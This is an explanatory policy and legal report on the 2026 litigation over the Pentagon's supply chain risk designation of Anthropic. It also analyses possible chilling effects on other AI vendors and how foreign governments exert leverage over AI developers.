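The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. On 4 June it told the court that the Pentagon had decided its request for reconsideration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion was in force for those three months, and a company with less money might not have survived them.

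#### No causal link to speech

The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. It rejected the retaliation claim because it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning at length.

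Katsas relied mainly on the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in the $200 million awards in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published his January essay on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic gave its final refusal. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and noted that in the same post Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

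This argument works well against the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI, but less well against Lin's narrower finding that officials punished the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon during the negotiations. Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement on 26 February, so the order of events cannot show which prompted the response.

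In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas discusses Hegseth's post but not Michael's complaint about the press. Yet the court drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from Michael's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The complaint strongly suggests at least some connection between the Pentagon's decision and speech, though it does not prove that the Pentagon would have spared a quieter vendor.

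### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, dissenting, concluded that Section 4713 did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly reports in its summary that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, which would be hard to reconcile with her dissent.

In comments in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, Bloomberg Government reported. If the definition requires hostile intent, it does not cover a company that openly states its limits, even if those limits are inconvenient.

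This position is narrower than Lin's. A court that adopted it could rule for Anthropic without deciding why Hegseth acted, which may appeal to judges who dislike examining officials' motives. But it would protect vendors less, because Congress could change the definition and officials could still retaliate by other means, such as declining to renew a contract.

### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings differ in more than their results, as the table shows.

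| Question | Lin, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, Section 4713 | Do the statutes explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can open refusal of a term create a supply chain risk? | No, the law covers covert, hostile acts | Yes, together with refusals built into the model | Largely |
| Did Anthropic deserve notice beforehand? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, prompt notice afterwards was enough | Partly |
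| Did officials act because of speech? | Yes | No, because of the refused term | No |
| Could Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic? | No | Not part of the case | Yes |

The two statutory readings can both be right, because Congress defined the risk more broadly in Section 4713, which may therefore cover companies that the other law does not. Just Security, however, argued that Anthropic fell outside both definitions, and Judge Henderson agreed about the broader one.

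The difference over notice is harder to explain. Section 4713 lets an agency act before giving notice in an emergency, while Section 3252 has no advance notice procedure. But a statute cannot reduce what the Constitution requires, and five weeks earlier the D.C. Circuit had held that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon labelled it. The majority could distinguish that case by citing the war with Iran. The Pentagon would then have to explain why it was too dangerous to wait 30 days for a reply when Claude was safe enough to use for another six months.

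The courts disagree on speech, though both considered the same post, the same negotiations and decisions that Hegseth signed on the same day. They disagree partly because they stated the test differently. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, then required the government to prove it would have acted anyway. Under Katsas's test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When an official has mixed motives, the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

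The evidence looks more mixed than either court found it. Lin thought no reasonable factfinder could rule for the government, while two experienced appeals judges saw no causal link at all. Hegseth wanted the term, and he was also angry that Anthropic had taken the argument to the press. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, agrees that the evidence is mixed, it could order a trial on motive instead of choosing between the two readings.

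### A vendor that refuses and keeps quiet

Suppose another developer has sold the Pentagon a model for two years under a usage policy that forbids autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then asks it to allow "any lawful use". The developer declines in a polite private email, offers to help with a handover, and never mentions the request in public.

If the Pentagon simply lets the contract run out, the developer has almost no case under either ruling. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The developer could argue that its email was protected speech, since Lin counted private explanations as protected, but the Pentagon would answer that it was responding to the refusal, not to the developer's reasons.

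Suppose the Pentagon designates the developer under Section 4713. On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the developer would probably lose. Its silence would help the government, because nobody could point to a hostile press campaign as the real motive. The developer's best hope would be to show that its facts were different. Katsas relied on actual refusals and on an argument about a live operation, and a developer with neither could say that the Pentagon was guessing. But nearly every frontier model refuses some requests, so officials could usually find an example.

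Under Section 3252, Lin's findings on retaliation would help the developer much less than they helped Anthropic, because they rest on public criticism and angry official replies, and this case has neither. The government told Lin it would have treated a silent vendor the same way. She found that it had failed to prove this, but did not rule on whether such treatment would be lawful.

The rest of her ruling would still protect the developer. A refusal, whether polite or loud, is not a covert attack, so the definition would not fit. Hegseth would still have to consider milder measures and would have no power to order contractors to stop all business with the company. The developer could win on those grounds without raising the First Amendment.

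A developer's due process claim would depend on how widely the Pentagon publicised the designation. Stigma-plus requires damage to the company's reputation, and a designation known to only a few contracting officers might cause little. Section 3252 lets a secretary limit disclosure, and doing so also rules out some legal challenges. A developer that avoids publicity could therefore be left with less evidence and fewer claims than Anthropic had if officials exclude it quietly.

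Judging by these rulings, a vendor that expects trouble is better off explaining its position in public early, at least in California, because that makes retaliation easier to prove. Officials would do better to say nothing and use Section 4713, because much of the evidence against the government in Lin's court came from two social media posts that procurement law did not require.

### The appeals

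On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. A majority of them must agree, which seldom happens. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although the legislative history describes a different kind of threat. That may not persuade judges who distrust legislative history, but Frazier notes that Supreme Court justices of differing views have recently looked beyond the text of statutes.

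The case was still open on 16 November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its file. If the full court declines to hear it, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to do so. Until a higher court intervenes, Katsas's reading applies to every vendor that an agency excludes under Section 4713, because Congress sent all challenges to those exclusions to the D.C. Circuit.

The government's Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction was on hold when Lin ruled in August, because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision in the related case. Her final judgment superseded that injunction, so the government would need to appeal against the judgment itself to have the merits reviewed. It normally has 60 days to do so, and it is unconfirmed whether it did. Lin refused to pause the judgment for even seven days, noting that the government had been under the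 earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

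## Does punishing one vendor deter the others?

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude other AI vendors on much the same grounds as Anthropic, so every company that sells models to the government has a reason to avoid the same treatment. A chilling effect occurs when people or firms that have not been punished stay silent or stay away because someone else was. Vendors have not stayed away from the Pentagon since February 2026. It is much harder to tell whether they have become more compliant or quieter, and either change could affect AI safeguards more than the loss of a few bidders would.

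### Leaving, staying out, giving in and keeping quiet

A vendor that fears being punished as Anthropic was can leave the defence market, never enter it, or stay and either accept every term or keep its disagreements private.

| Response | Competition | Prices | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | One supplier fewer, and the military has to replace its product | Remaining vendors can ask for more | The vendor's limits leave with it |
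| Never enter | Fewer bidders, though nobody sees who is missing | Higher than they would have been | The military never gets the vendor's methods or warnings |
| Accept all terms | As many suppliers as before, offering more similar terms | Little change, unless vendors charge for the risk | Contract limits go, though trained refusals may stay |
| Keep quiet | As many suppliers as before | Little change | Private limits may survive, but outsiders cannot check them |

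The price column is the least certain. Anthropic sold Claude to federal agencies for one dollar. A developer that charges so little is hoping to earn money later or elsewhere, so it might accept some extra risk without raising its price.

The Pentagon would regard some of these responses as a success. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" at the start is less likely to surprise a commander later. If a company would object in the middle of a war, the military is better off learning that before it builds anything on the company's model, so on this view deterring such a company from bidding does no harm.

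That argument is weaker for vendors that keep quiet. Developers know how their own models fail, and the Pentagon most needs to hear about those failures when the news is unwelcome. An engineer who has seen officials treat a public warning as hostile may describe a serious weakness as a minor one, even in private.

### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose a contract is worth G to a firm, and a blacklisting would cost it L. L counts only business that the firm would have kept if it had never sold to the military. Taking the contract adds p to the firm's chance of being blacklisted. The firm should sign if

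G > p × L.

Suppose the gain from signing (G) is $200 million, the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 awards, and the possible loss (L) is $2 billion, a low reading of the "multiple billions" that Anthropic said it could lose. The expected loss equals the gain when signing raises the risk of that loss (p) by 10 percentage points. If the added risk is 5 points, the expected loss is $100 million and the firm signs, but at 15 points it is $300 million and the firm stays out.

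The answer depends heavily on G. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each of at least two developers at signing. If a contract were worth only that much, an added risk of a tenth of a percentage point would deter them from signing. Developers keep signing, so they must value the business at more than the committed money, think the risk is tiny, or doubt that staying out would keep them safe.

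Suppose the worst the government can do is cancel the contract. The firm then loses only revenue it would not have had if it had stayed out, so signing is worthwhile unless entering the market is expensive. If security vetting and engineering cost $20 million, the firm should sign a $200 million contract as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of keeping it. A government that goes no further than cancelling contracts therefore deters very few vendors.

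Fear of government coercion is also no reason to avoid defence work if staying out gives no protection. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on laws that apply even to developers with no defence contract. If a firm thinks it faces a 12 percent chance of severe government action whether or not it sells to the Pentagon, then signing adds no risk (p is zero) and it should sign for any positive G. If it believes cooperative suppliers are safer than outsiders, fear becomes a reason to sign.

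The most important change to the model is to let the firm choose its terms. Suppose the added risk is 15 points for a supplier with public limits like Anthropic's and 2 points for one that accepts everything.

| Choice | Contract | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep public limits | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sign and accept all terms | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |

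The firm signs and gives up its limits. It would keep them only if they were worth more than $260 million to it, perhaps because they maintained customers' trust, stopped staff from leaving, or were a matter of principle. A count of suppliers would show no deterrence, even though the firm gave up its limits because of the threat.

Real firms do not know p. They have one case to learn from, and each can reason that it is not much like Anthropic. Company boards may also give a small chance of ruin more weight than it has in this calculation.

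### Contractors that dropped Claude

The Pentagon began alerting its contractors before it had designated any vendor. On 25 February, two days before the ultimatum expired, it asked two major defence contractors to assess how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The government did not dispute that many of them then started looking for ways to stop using Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports a CNBC interview with Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups. He said ten of the firm's portfolio companies had "backed off" Claude for defence work and were replacing it. His account is some of the better evidence on start-ups because he had no obvious stake in the lawsuit, but it covers only one investor's portfolio.

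The reaction spread beyond defence. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic said in court evidence, cited by Trope, that the switch cost it more than $100 million in expected revenue. The government did not contest the evidence, but the figure is Anthropic's own forecast.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" among the hundred or more business customers who contacted Anthropic, but did not say how many of them left. A worried customer may well renew after its lawyers read the order.

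Anthropic gave its customers and the court rather different impressions of the danger, each of which suited the company. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Within days the company told the court in California that it could lose billions. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered, while the forecast allowed for customers who would obey Hegseth's much broader post or avoid Anthropic as a precaution.

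The company also estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures stood. Nobody has been able to test the estimate, because the California court blocked most of the measures within a month.

Court orders undid only part of the damage. In April the government reported that agencies were restoring access to Claude, and that it had asked one contractor to offer Anthropic's products again on the old terms. But as Trope points out, an injunction against the government cannot make private companies return to a supplier they have left. After the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

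All this is good evidence that a blacklisting can do a vendor great harm, which makes L large. It is weak evidence about whether other vendors now avoid the Pentagon. The contractors that dropped Claude did so to keep their military business, which if anything shows how much they wanted it.

The largest companies were less easily deterred. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April, while one designation was still in force, and all four were on the Pentagon's list of suppliers approved for classified work on 1 May. By then a court had blocked the order to cut all ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon also needs these companies' cloud services and chips, so they could take a risk that a ten-person start-up could not.

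### What the industry says it fears

TechNet and three other trade associations made the most direct prediction of deterrence. They warned in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. They argued that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding without following the steps Congress required, so a company could no longer rely on the rules to judge what it was risking.

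They also said that contracts had already ended and partnerships had frozen. Some members had found no workable substitute for parts of what Claude did for them, and faced rebuilding products that they had spent years testing. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself is simple, but reworking everything that engineers have built around it is not.

Companies could not tell how far the ban went. One question in the brief was whether a cloud platform that offers Claude among dozens of other models could keep hosting it for customers with no government connection. An unclear rule can deter more than a clear one, because a cautious company avoids everything the rule might cover.

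The associations are interested parties, because their members sell to the government and would gain from limits on its power to exclude them, and many of those members use Claude. The brief does not name any company that had left the defence market or declined to bid. However, at least one of the four groups represents AI developers, some of which presumably compete with Anthropic and could profit from its exclusion. Their association opposed the exclusion anyway, which makes the stated fear more believable.

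Companies may have preferred to speak through an association because it exposed them less than speaking in their own names. That would fit a chilling effect, but it is weak evidence of one because trade groups routinely file briefs in important cases.

In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. They too had a view about who should win, and their signatures show that at least 38 people were not too frightened to speak. Nobody has reported how many colleagues they asked who refused to sign, which would be more useful to know.

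As part of her retaliation finding, Judge Lin accepted that the measures would discourage an ordinary speaker, and the government did not contest this. The legal test concerns a hypothetical person, so she did not have to find that any particular company had stopped speaking out.

Lawyers who advise contractors have mostly advised caution. Trope thinks the risks are new because they "do not derive from the contractual relationship". A company can usually estimate the risk of a late delivery or a broken clause, but nobody accused Anthropic of breaching its contract. By April, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer had published *Anthropic’s 'Supply Chain' Designation* (2026), a guide to business risk and precautions for AI companies. Lawyers earn money from worried clients, so their warnings may overstate the danger. But companies act on legal advice, so even an inaccurate warning can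 change their behaviour.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Speaking out may help a vendor prove retaliation, as it helped Anthropic in California, but most businesses would rather keep quiet and hope they never need to sue.

On 27 February, Anthropic called the designation a "dangerous precedent" for any American company that negotiates with the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company made a similar argument in its October request for a rehearing, saying the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has a stake in the court accepting it.

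In at least one counterexample, industry objections led GSA to soften its civilian "any lawful" clause. Companies and their associations were evidently still willing to oppose contract terms publicly when many of them could do so together and no single vendor stood out.

### Eight agreements in nine weeks

The best evidence against deterrence is that, nine weeks after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. One was Reflection, a young company with much less to fall back on than Google. If the blacklisting had made the defence market look too dangerous to enter, a start-up should have been among the first to stay out.

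Competition for classified work also increased, because Claude was no longer the only model on those networks. Michael told CNBC on the day of the announcement that the agreements gave the Pentagon "diversity of supply", Breaking Defense reported. The agreements did diversify supply, but the Pentagon could have added suppliers without blacklisting the one it had.

The list of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. Only OpenAI, Google and xAI were in a position like Anthropic's, and all three were already Pentagon vendors, so none of them was deciding whether to enter the market. The list also leaves out any company that turned the Pentagon down.

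A company may sign because it thinks the law is a sufficient limit or trusts the Pentagon to treat it fairly. It may also sign out of fear, accepting "lawful operational use" to avoid the treatment Anthropic received. The signature doesn't show which reason applied. In the model above, the second vendor signs even though it would have kept its limits with an ordinary buyer. Identifying a company's motive would require knowing what it asked for before it signed.

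OpenAI's case offers a little evidence. Three days after the break, the company got the Pentagon to tighten the surveillance terms in its contract. A panicked vendor would not have publicly reopened its contract that week. But OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", so its success suggests that the Pentagon would still negotiate wording with a company that had conceded the principle.

### The competition to drop limits

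Fear of blacklisting cannot explain some of the concessions, because they came before the punishment. By 19 February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Those deals were part of a competition for military users, and the public threats against Anthropic had barely begun.

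Ordinary competition is enough to explain why developers give way. If two developers both want to forbid autonomous weapons and both hold out, the Pentagon has to accept the limit or do without a leading model. If only one holds out, the other gets the contract, and the holdout loses money without preventing the weapons use. Because each developer can see this, each has a reason to give way before the other does. They could agree in advance to hold out, but an agreement between rivals to refuse a customer's terms might break competition law.

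eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that on 27 February OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, hours after the government moved against Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on television that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, and more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to take the same position. OpenAI's contract does address both uses covered by those red lines, but it also includes the "lawful" wording that the Pentagon wanted and Anthropic had refused.

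Blacklisting adds to this pressure because a vendor that holds out risks losing customers everywhere, not just one contract. It is doubtful that it added much in 2026. Michael had approached OpenAI after the Venezuela raid in January, well before Anthropic was designated, and OpenAI wanted the work. The Pentagon would probably have found replacements on terms it liked even if it had simply let its contracts with Anthropic end. If so, the punishment gained the government little beyond what an ordinary change of supplier would have. Its effect may come later, when a vendor with no close rival has to decide whether to refuse a government request.

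This competition benefits the military in some ways. A buyer with several suppliers ought to get better terms, and nobody objects when vendors compete to offer faster delivery. But when vendors compete by offering weaker safeguards, some of the harm falls on people outside the contract, such as Americans whose location records end up in a database. Neither the vendor nor the Pentagon has to account for that harm when they agree on a price.

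### Anthropic kept growing

Other companies will also have noticed that Anthropic survived. In March, the Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would put "pencils down" on Anthropic projects, and called the situation a nightmare for the company. By October, Anthropic was preparing to go public. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), an AFP report, describes rapidly growing sales and risks that include the conflict with the Trump administration.

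Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. A company plans a sale that large only if it expects investors to accept the risk of a hostile defence secretary.

Refusing the Pentagon may have made Anthropic more popular with the public. On 28 February, the day after the posts, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to a CNBC article republished by LightSource. Gains like this reduce L. If a blacklisting costs a firm $2 billion in lost contracts but brings in $1 billion from people who admire its stand, the net loss is $1 billion, and the added risk needed to deter the firm doubles to 20 percentage points.

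Blacklisting can hurt a vendor even when its sales rise. An injunction protected Anthropic from the broadest measures for most of the year. Businesses also badly wanted its products, above all its coding tool, and demand for AI was growing so fast that sales could rise despite serious losses from the dispute. Those losses should be measured against what Anthropic would have sold without the dispute, which nobody knows. A smaller developer with one weak product and no money for two lawsuits would find the same events more discouraging.

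Forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. After the June export order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders would have a "chilling effect" on research, because OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours, but the order stayed in place for another two weeks. OpenAI and its rivals have since released many new models, though they may have held some back or released them more cautiously.

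### Start-ups and employees

Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI, two small companies that build AI for military customers, reported a surge of interest after the break, according to The American Bazaar. Companies have a reason to overstate demand, and interest may not lead to contracts. But the reports are plausible, because a start-up that sells only to the military has little civilian business for a blacklisting to destroy. L is therefore small for it, and almost any contract is worth taking. The threat of blacklisting should most deter companies with a large commercial business, which are the ones that make frontier models.

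In an earlier dispute, the government did not punish Google for deciding not to renew its Maven contract in 2018. Google went on to win work on detecting rust on Navy ships, maintaining Air Force aircraft and securing the Pentagon's cloud systems, along with part of a large CIA contract. Trope concludes that a developer can be very useful to the military without being "all-in". In late 2019 the head of the Defense Innovation Unit said that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project, but this official wanted to show that Silicon Valley was still interested, and there is no comparable figure for 2026.

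Employees can push a company to resist the Pentagon's terms, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. A firm that accepts every term may avoid trouble with the Pentagon but lose people it cannot easily replace. Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI is the clearest known example, though a single departure does not show that employees would leave in large numbers.

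The protests were also smaller than in 2018. More than 3,000 Google employees signed the Maven letter, about ten times as many as signed the letter supporting Anthropic's position. The comparison is rough, because the Maven letter opposed a contract that the signers' own company was already carrying out, and staff in 2026 had only days to sign. Staff may also have become more willing to work with the military, or more worried about their jobs. Worry about jobs would be a chilling effect inside the companies, caused by employers rather than the government. The signature counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

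### How to measure deterrence

There appears to be no public survey of AI companies on whether the dispute changed their plans, and there is no public comparison of the number of bids before and after it. The Pentagon has much of the data needed to measure any effect, because it knows who bids for each contract and keeps the contract drafts.

Bidding data would need a comparison group, because the war or a change in budgets might have reduced bidding on all contracts. Suppose AI contracts drew an average of 12 bids before February 2026 and 9 afterwards, while ordinary software contracts fell from 12 to 11. The better estimate of the drop specific to AI contracts would then be two bids rather than three. Researchers could refine the estimate by separating firms with large civilian businesses from firms that sell only to the military, since the model predicts that the first group will retreat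 more.

Comparing bidding before and after the court rulings would also help. If fear of blacklisting drives bidding, its effect should have weakened after the injunction of 26 March and returned after the D.C. Circuit's decision on 25 September. A steady trend across both dates would point to some other cause. The test is imperfect because the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

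Bid counts would miss vendors that kept bidding but gave up their limits on use. Finding them would require comparing the usage policy each vendor first proposed with the one it signed, for contracts before and after the break. If vendors proposed limits and lost them in negotiation, that would show the Pentagon was bargaining hard, but if they stopped proposing limits after the break, that would be much closer to a chilling effect. Auditors with clearances could make this comparison without publishing any classified clauses.

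Silence is the hardest response to measure, because a company afraid to criticise the Pentagon may also be afraid to admit that fear in a survey. Researchers can avoid asking about it directly by giving half the respondents a list of four ordinary reasons for not bidding, such as cost or paperwork, and asking only how many apply. The other half get the same list with a fifth reason, fear of government retaliation. If the first group reports an average of 1.8 reasons and the second 2.1, fear of retaliation is a reason for about 30 percent of companies, and no individual company has to admit it. The survey would have to include firms that have never sold to the government, since the most deterred firms will not be on any list of contractors.

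## How does government leverage over AI vendors work outside the United States?

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's other business because many of Claude's potential customers also hold US defence contracts. Few other governments have that kind of leverage over a frontier developer. France and China have domestic developers and laws that can oblige them to help. Most other states buy from American companies, so they can get only what the vendor will sell and the US government allows.

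### France and Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's only serious contender in frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services and some public research bodies access to Mistral's models, run on infrastructure that France controls. The full terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral kept any limits on use. Such limits may not matter much, because Mistral has released many of its models as open weights under a licence that permits any use, and the ministry can keep copies of those whatever the company later decides.

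French law also gives the government strong powers to compel supply. Under a military planning law of August 2023, the Council of Ministers can requisition any person, company, goods or services to meet a serious threat to the country or to honour its defence commitments. The state must pay compensation. A separate provision lets officials order a company to fill defence orders before its other commitments, much as the US Defense Production Act does. Unlike the US Act, which excludes employment contracts, the French requisition power can apply to individuals, so it might cover the engineers needed to retrain a model. No French court appears to have considered that question.

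In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, threatened to use these powers against the missile maker MBDA. He complained that it was delivering its Aster missiles too slowly and said he did not rule out requisitions. There is no public sign that anyone has had to threaten Mistral, and a government has little reason to coerce a vendor that wants the work and sets few conditions. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues for European independence in AI, and the company works with Helsing, a German defence start-up.

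The state has some influence over Mistral's ownership too. The economy ministry can block non-European investors from taking control of a sensitive AI company, and the public investment bank Bpifrance holds a small stake. But Mistral's largest outside investor is ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, and several others are American. France can order Mistral to serve the French army first, but Mistral trains its models on chips from Nvidia, which France can't order to supply them.

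### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. This general duty has no close American equivalent. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

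China's National Defense Law, revised in 2020, requires companies that take on defence research or military procurement to deliver goods and services of the required standard. It also lets the state requisition equipment, premises and other property for mobilisation, with compensation for direct losses. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires companies to carry out the tasks assigned to them once the state orders a mobilisation.

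Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence duty requires. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to US regulators, arguing that the law did not let agencies make the company plant back doors in its equipment. The law does require intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could get a court to enforce those limits against the security services. Clarke's point seems more important for an AI developer. Anthropic won in California because a judge was willing to interpret a statute against a defence secretary, and no comparable Chinese ruling is known.

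There is also no known case of a Chinese AI developer refusing a military request. Developers may always agree, officials may seldom need to ask, or refusals may happen quietly, and the secrecy duty makes it hard to tell which. Secrecy hides disputes in democracies too. The American public learned only six years later that Yahoo had been threatened with fines, but Yahoo could at least argue its case in court.

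Chinese technology companies have resisted the government on civilian matters. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to hand customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In November 2020, financial regulators halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause, but other companies could still see that public criticism might be punished. The state has also taken small stakes with special rights in some firms, including a 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary that came with a board seat.

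Developers have no chance to refuse many military uses, because a military laboratory can download a model with published weights and adapt it without asking. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. American developers that publish weights face the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back.

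### Britain and NATO as customers

The British government's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are non-binding memoranda of understanding, mostly about public services, research and the security of models. The defence ministry's binding contracts are with data and cloud companies. In 2025 it signed a £400 million deal with Google Cloud and awarded Palantir £240 million of work without a competition. Palantir's revenue is more than $4 billion a year, mostly from American customers. Losing the British work would do it little harm, but Britain would have to rebuild software that its armed forces use every day.

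Britain tried to compel a US technology company in 2025, with poor results. In January, officials secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act, to give them a way into encrypted iCloud backups. Apple instead stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users and challenged the order in a tribunal. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though British officials reportedly issued a narrower order in September, covering only British users. It helped Apple resist that it could give up a feature in one market and that its home government took its side.

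NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe. The purchase took six months from setting out the requirements, which was very fast by NATO's standards, and the alliance did not disclose the price. Wei and Shu propose testing purchases like this by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed a certification. They argue that allies don't all need the same model as long as they have compatible ways of recording where information came from, applying rules and getting human approval. This compatibility would help NATO replace a language model inside Maven, but would not help much if the alliance lost Maven itself.

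A third government can interrupt these arrangements without breaking any contract of its own. If the US government requires an export licence for a product, the vendor has to stop supplying foreign customers until it gets one, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the customer usually has no contractual remedy. How soon the customer notices depends on where the software runs. A model hosted on a server in Virginia becomes unavailable at once. Google's British contract is for a cloud disconnected from the company's public network. That cloud should keep working, although a ban would still cut off updates, spare parts and American engineers.

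In March 2025, while the United States was suspending military aid to Ukraine, the satellite company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government imagery programme at Washington's request. Access returned within about a week. The US was paying for the programme, so it was withdrawing its own help rather than blocking a sale.

### How allies responded in June 2026

The export controls of 12 June affected both paying customers and institutions testing Anthropic's models for cyber defence. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off, but also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days earlier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest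 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer of access that the EU lost within days. ENISA may therefore have lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using.

Britain asked for an exemption first, and its government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for one. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The source was anonymous and may have exaggerated, but no exemption came. Few allies had a better claim to one, since Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country and its AI Security Institute helps to test American models.

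Other leaders spoke more about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026)). But Macron was also trying to regain access to the models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks he led with G7 leaders and technology executives on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Brussels held its own talks with both the White House and Anthropic.

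None of this visibly changed the outcome. When Washington first relaxed the controls on 26 June, it approved only American trusted partners, Chatham House notes. Wider access returned after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, on terms that Washington and the company settled between themselves. Allied complaints may have hastened that return, since they embarrassed an administration that wanted allies to buy American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* points out that a government can't export its whole AI industry while refusing foreigners the best models.

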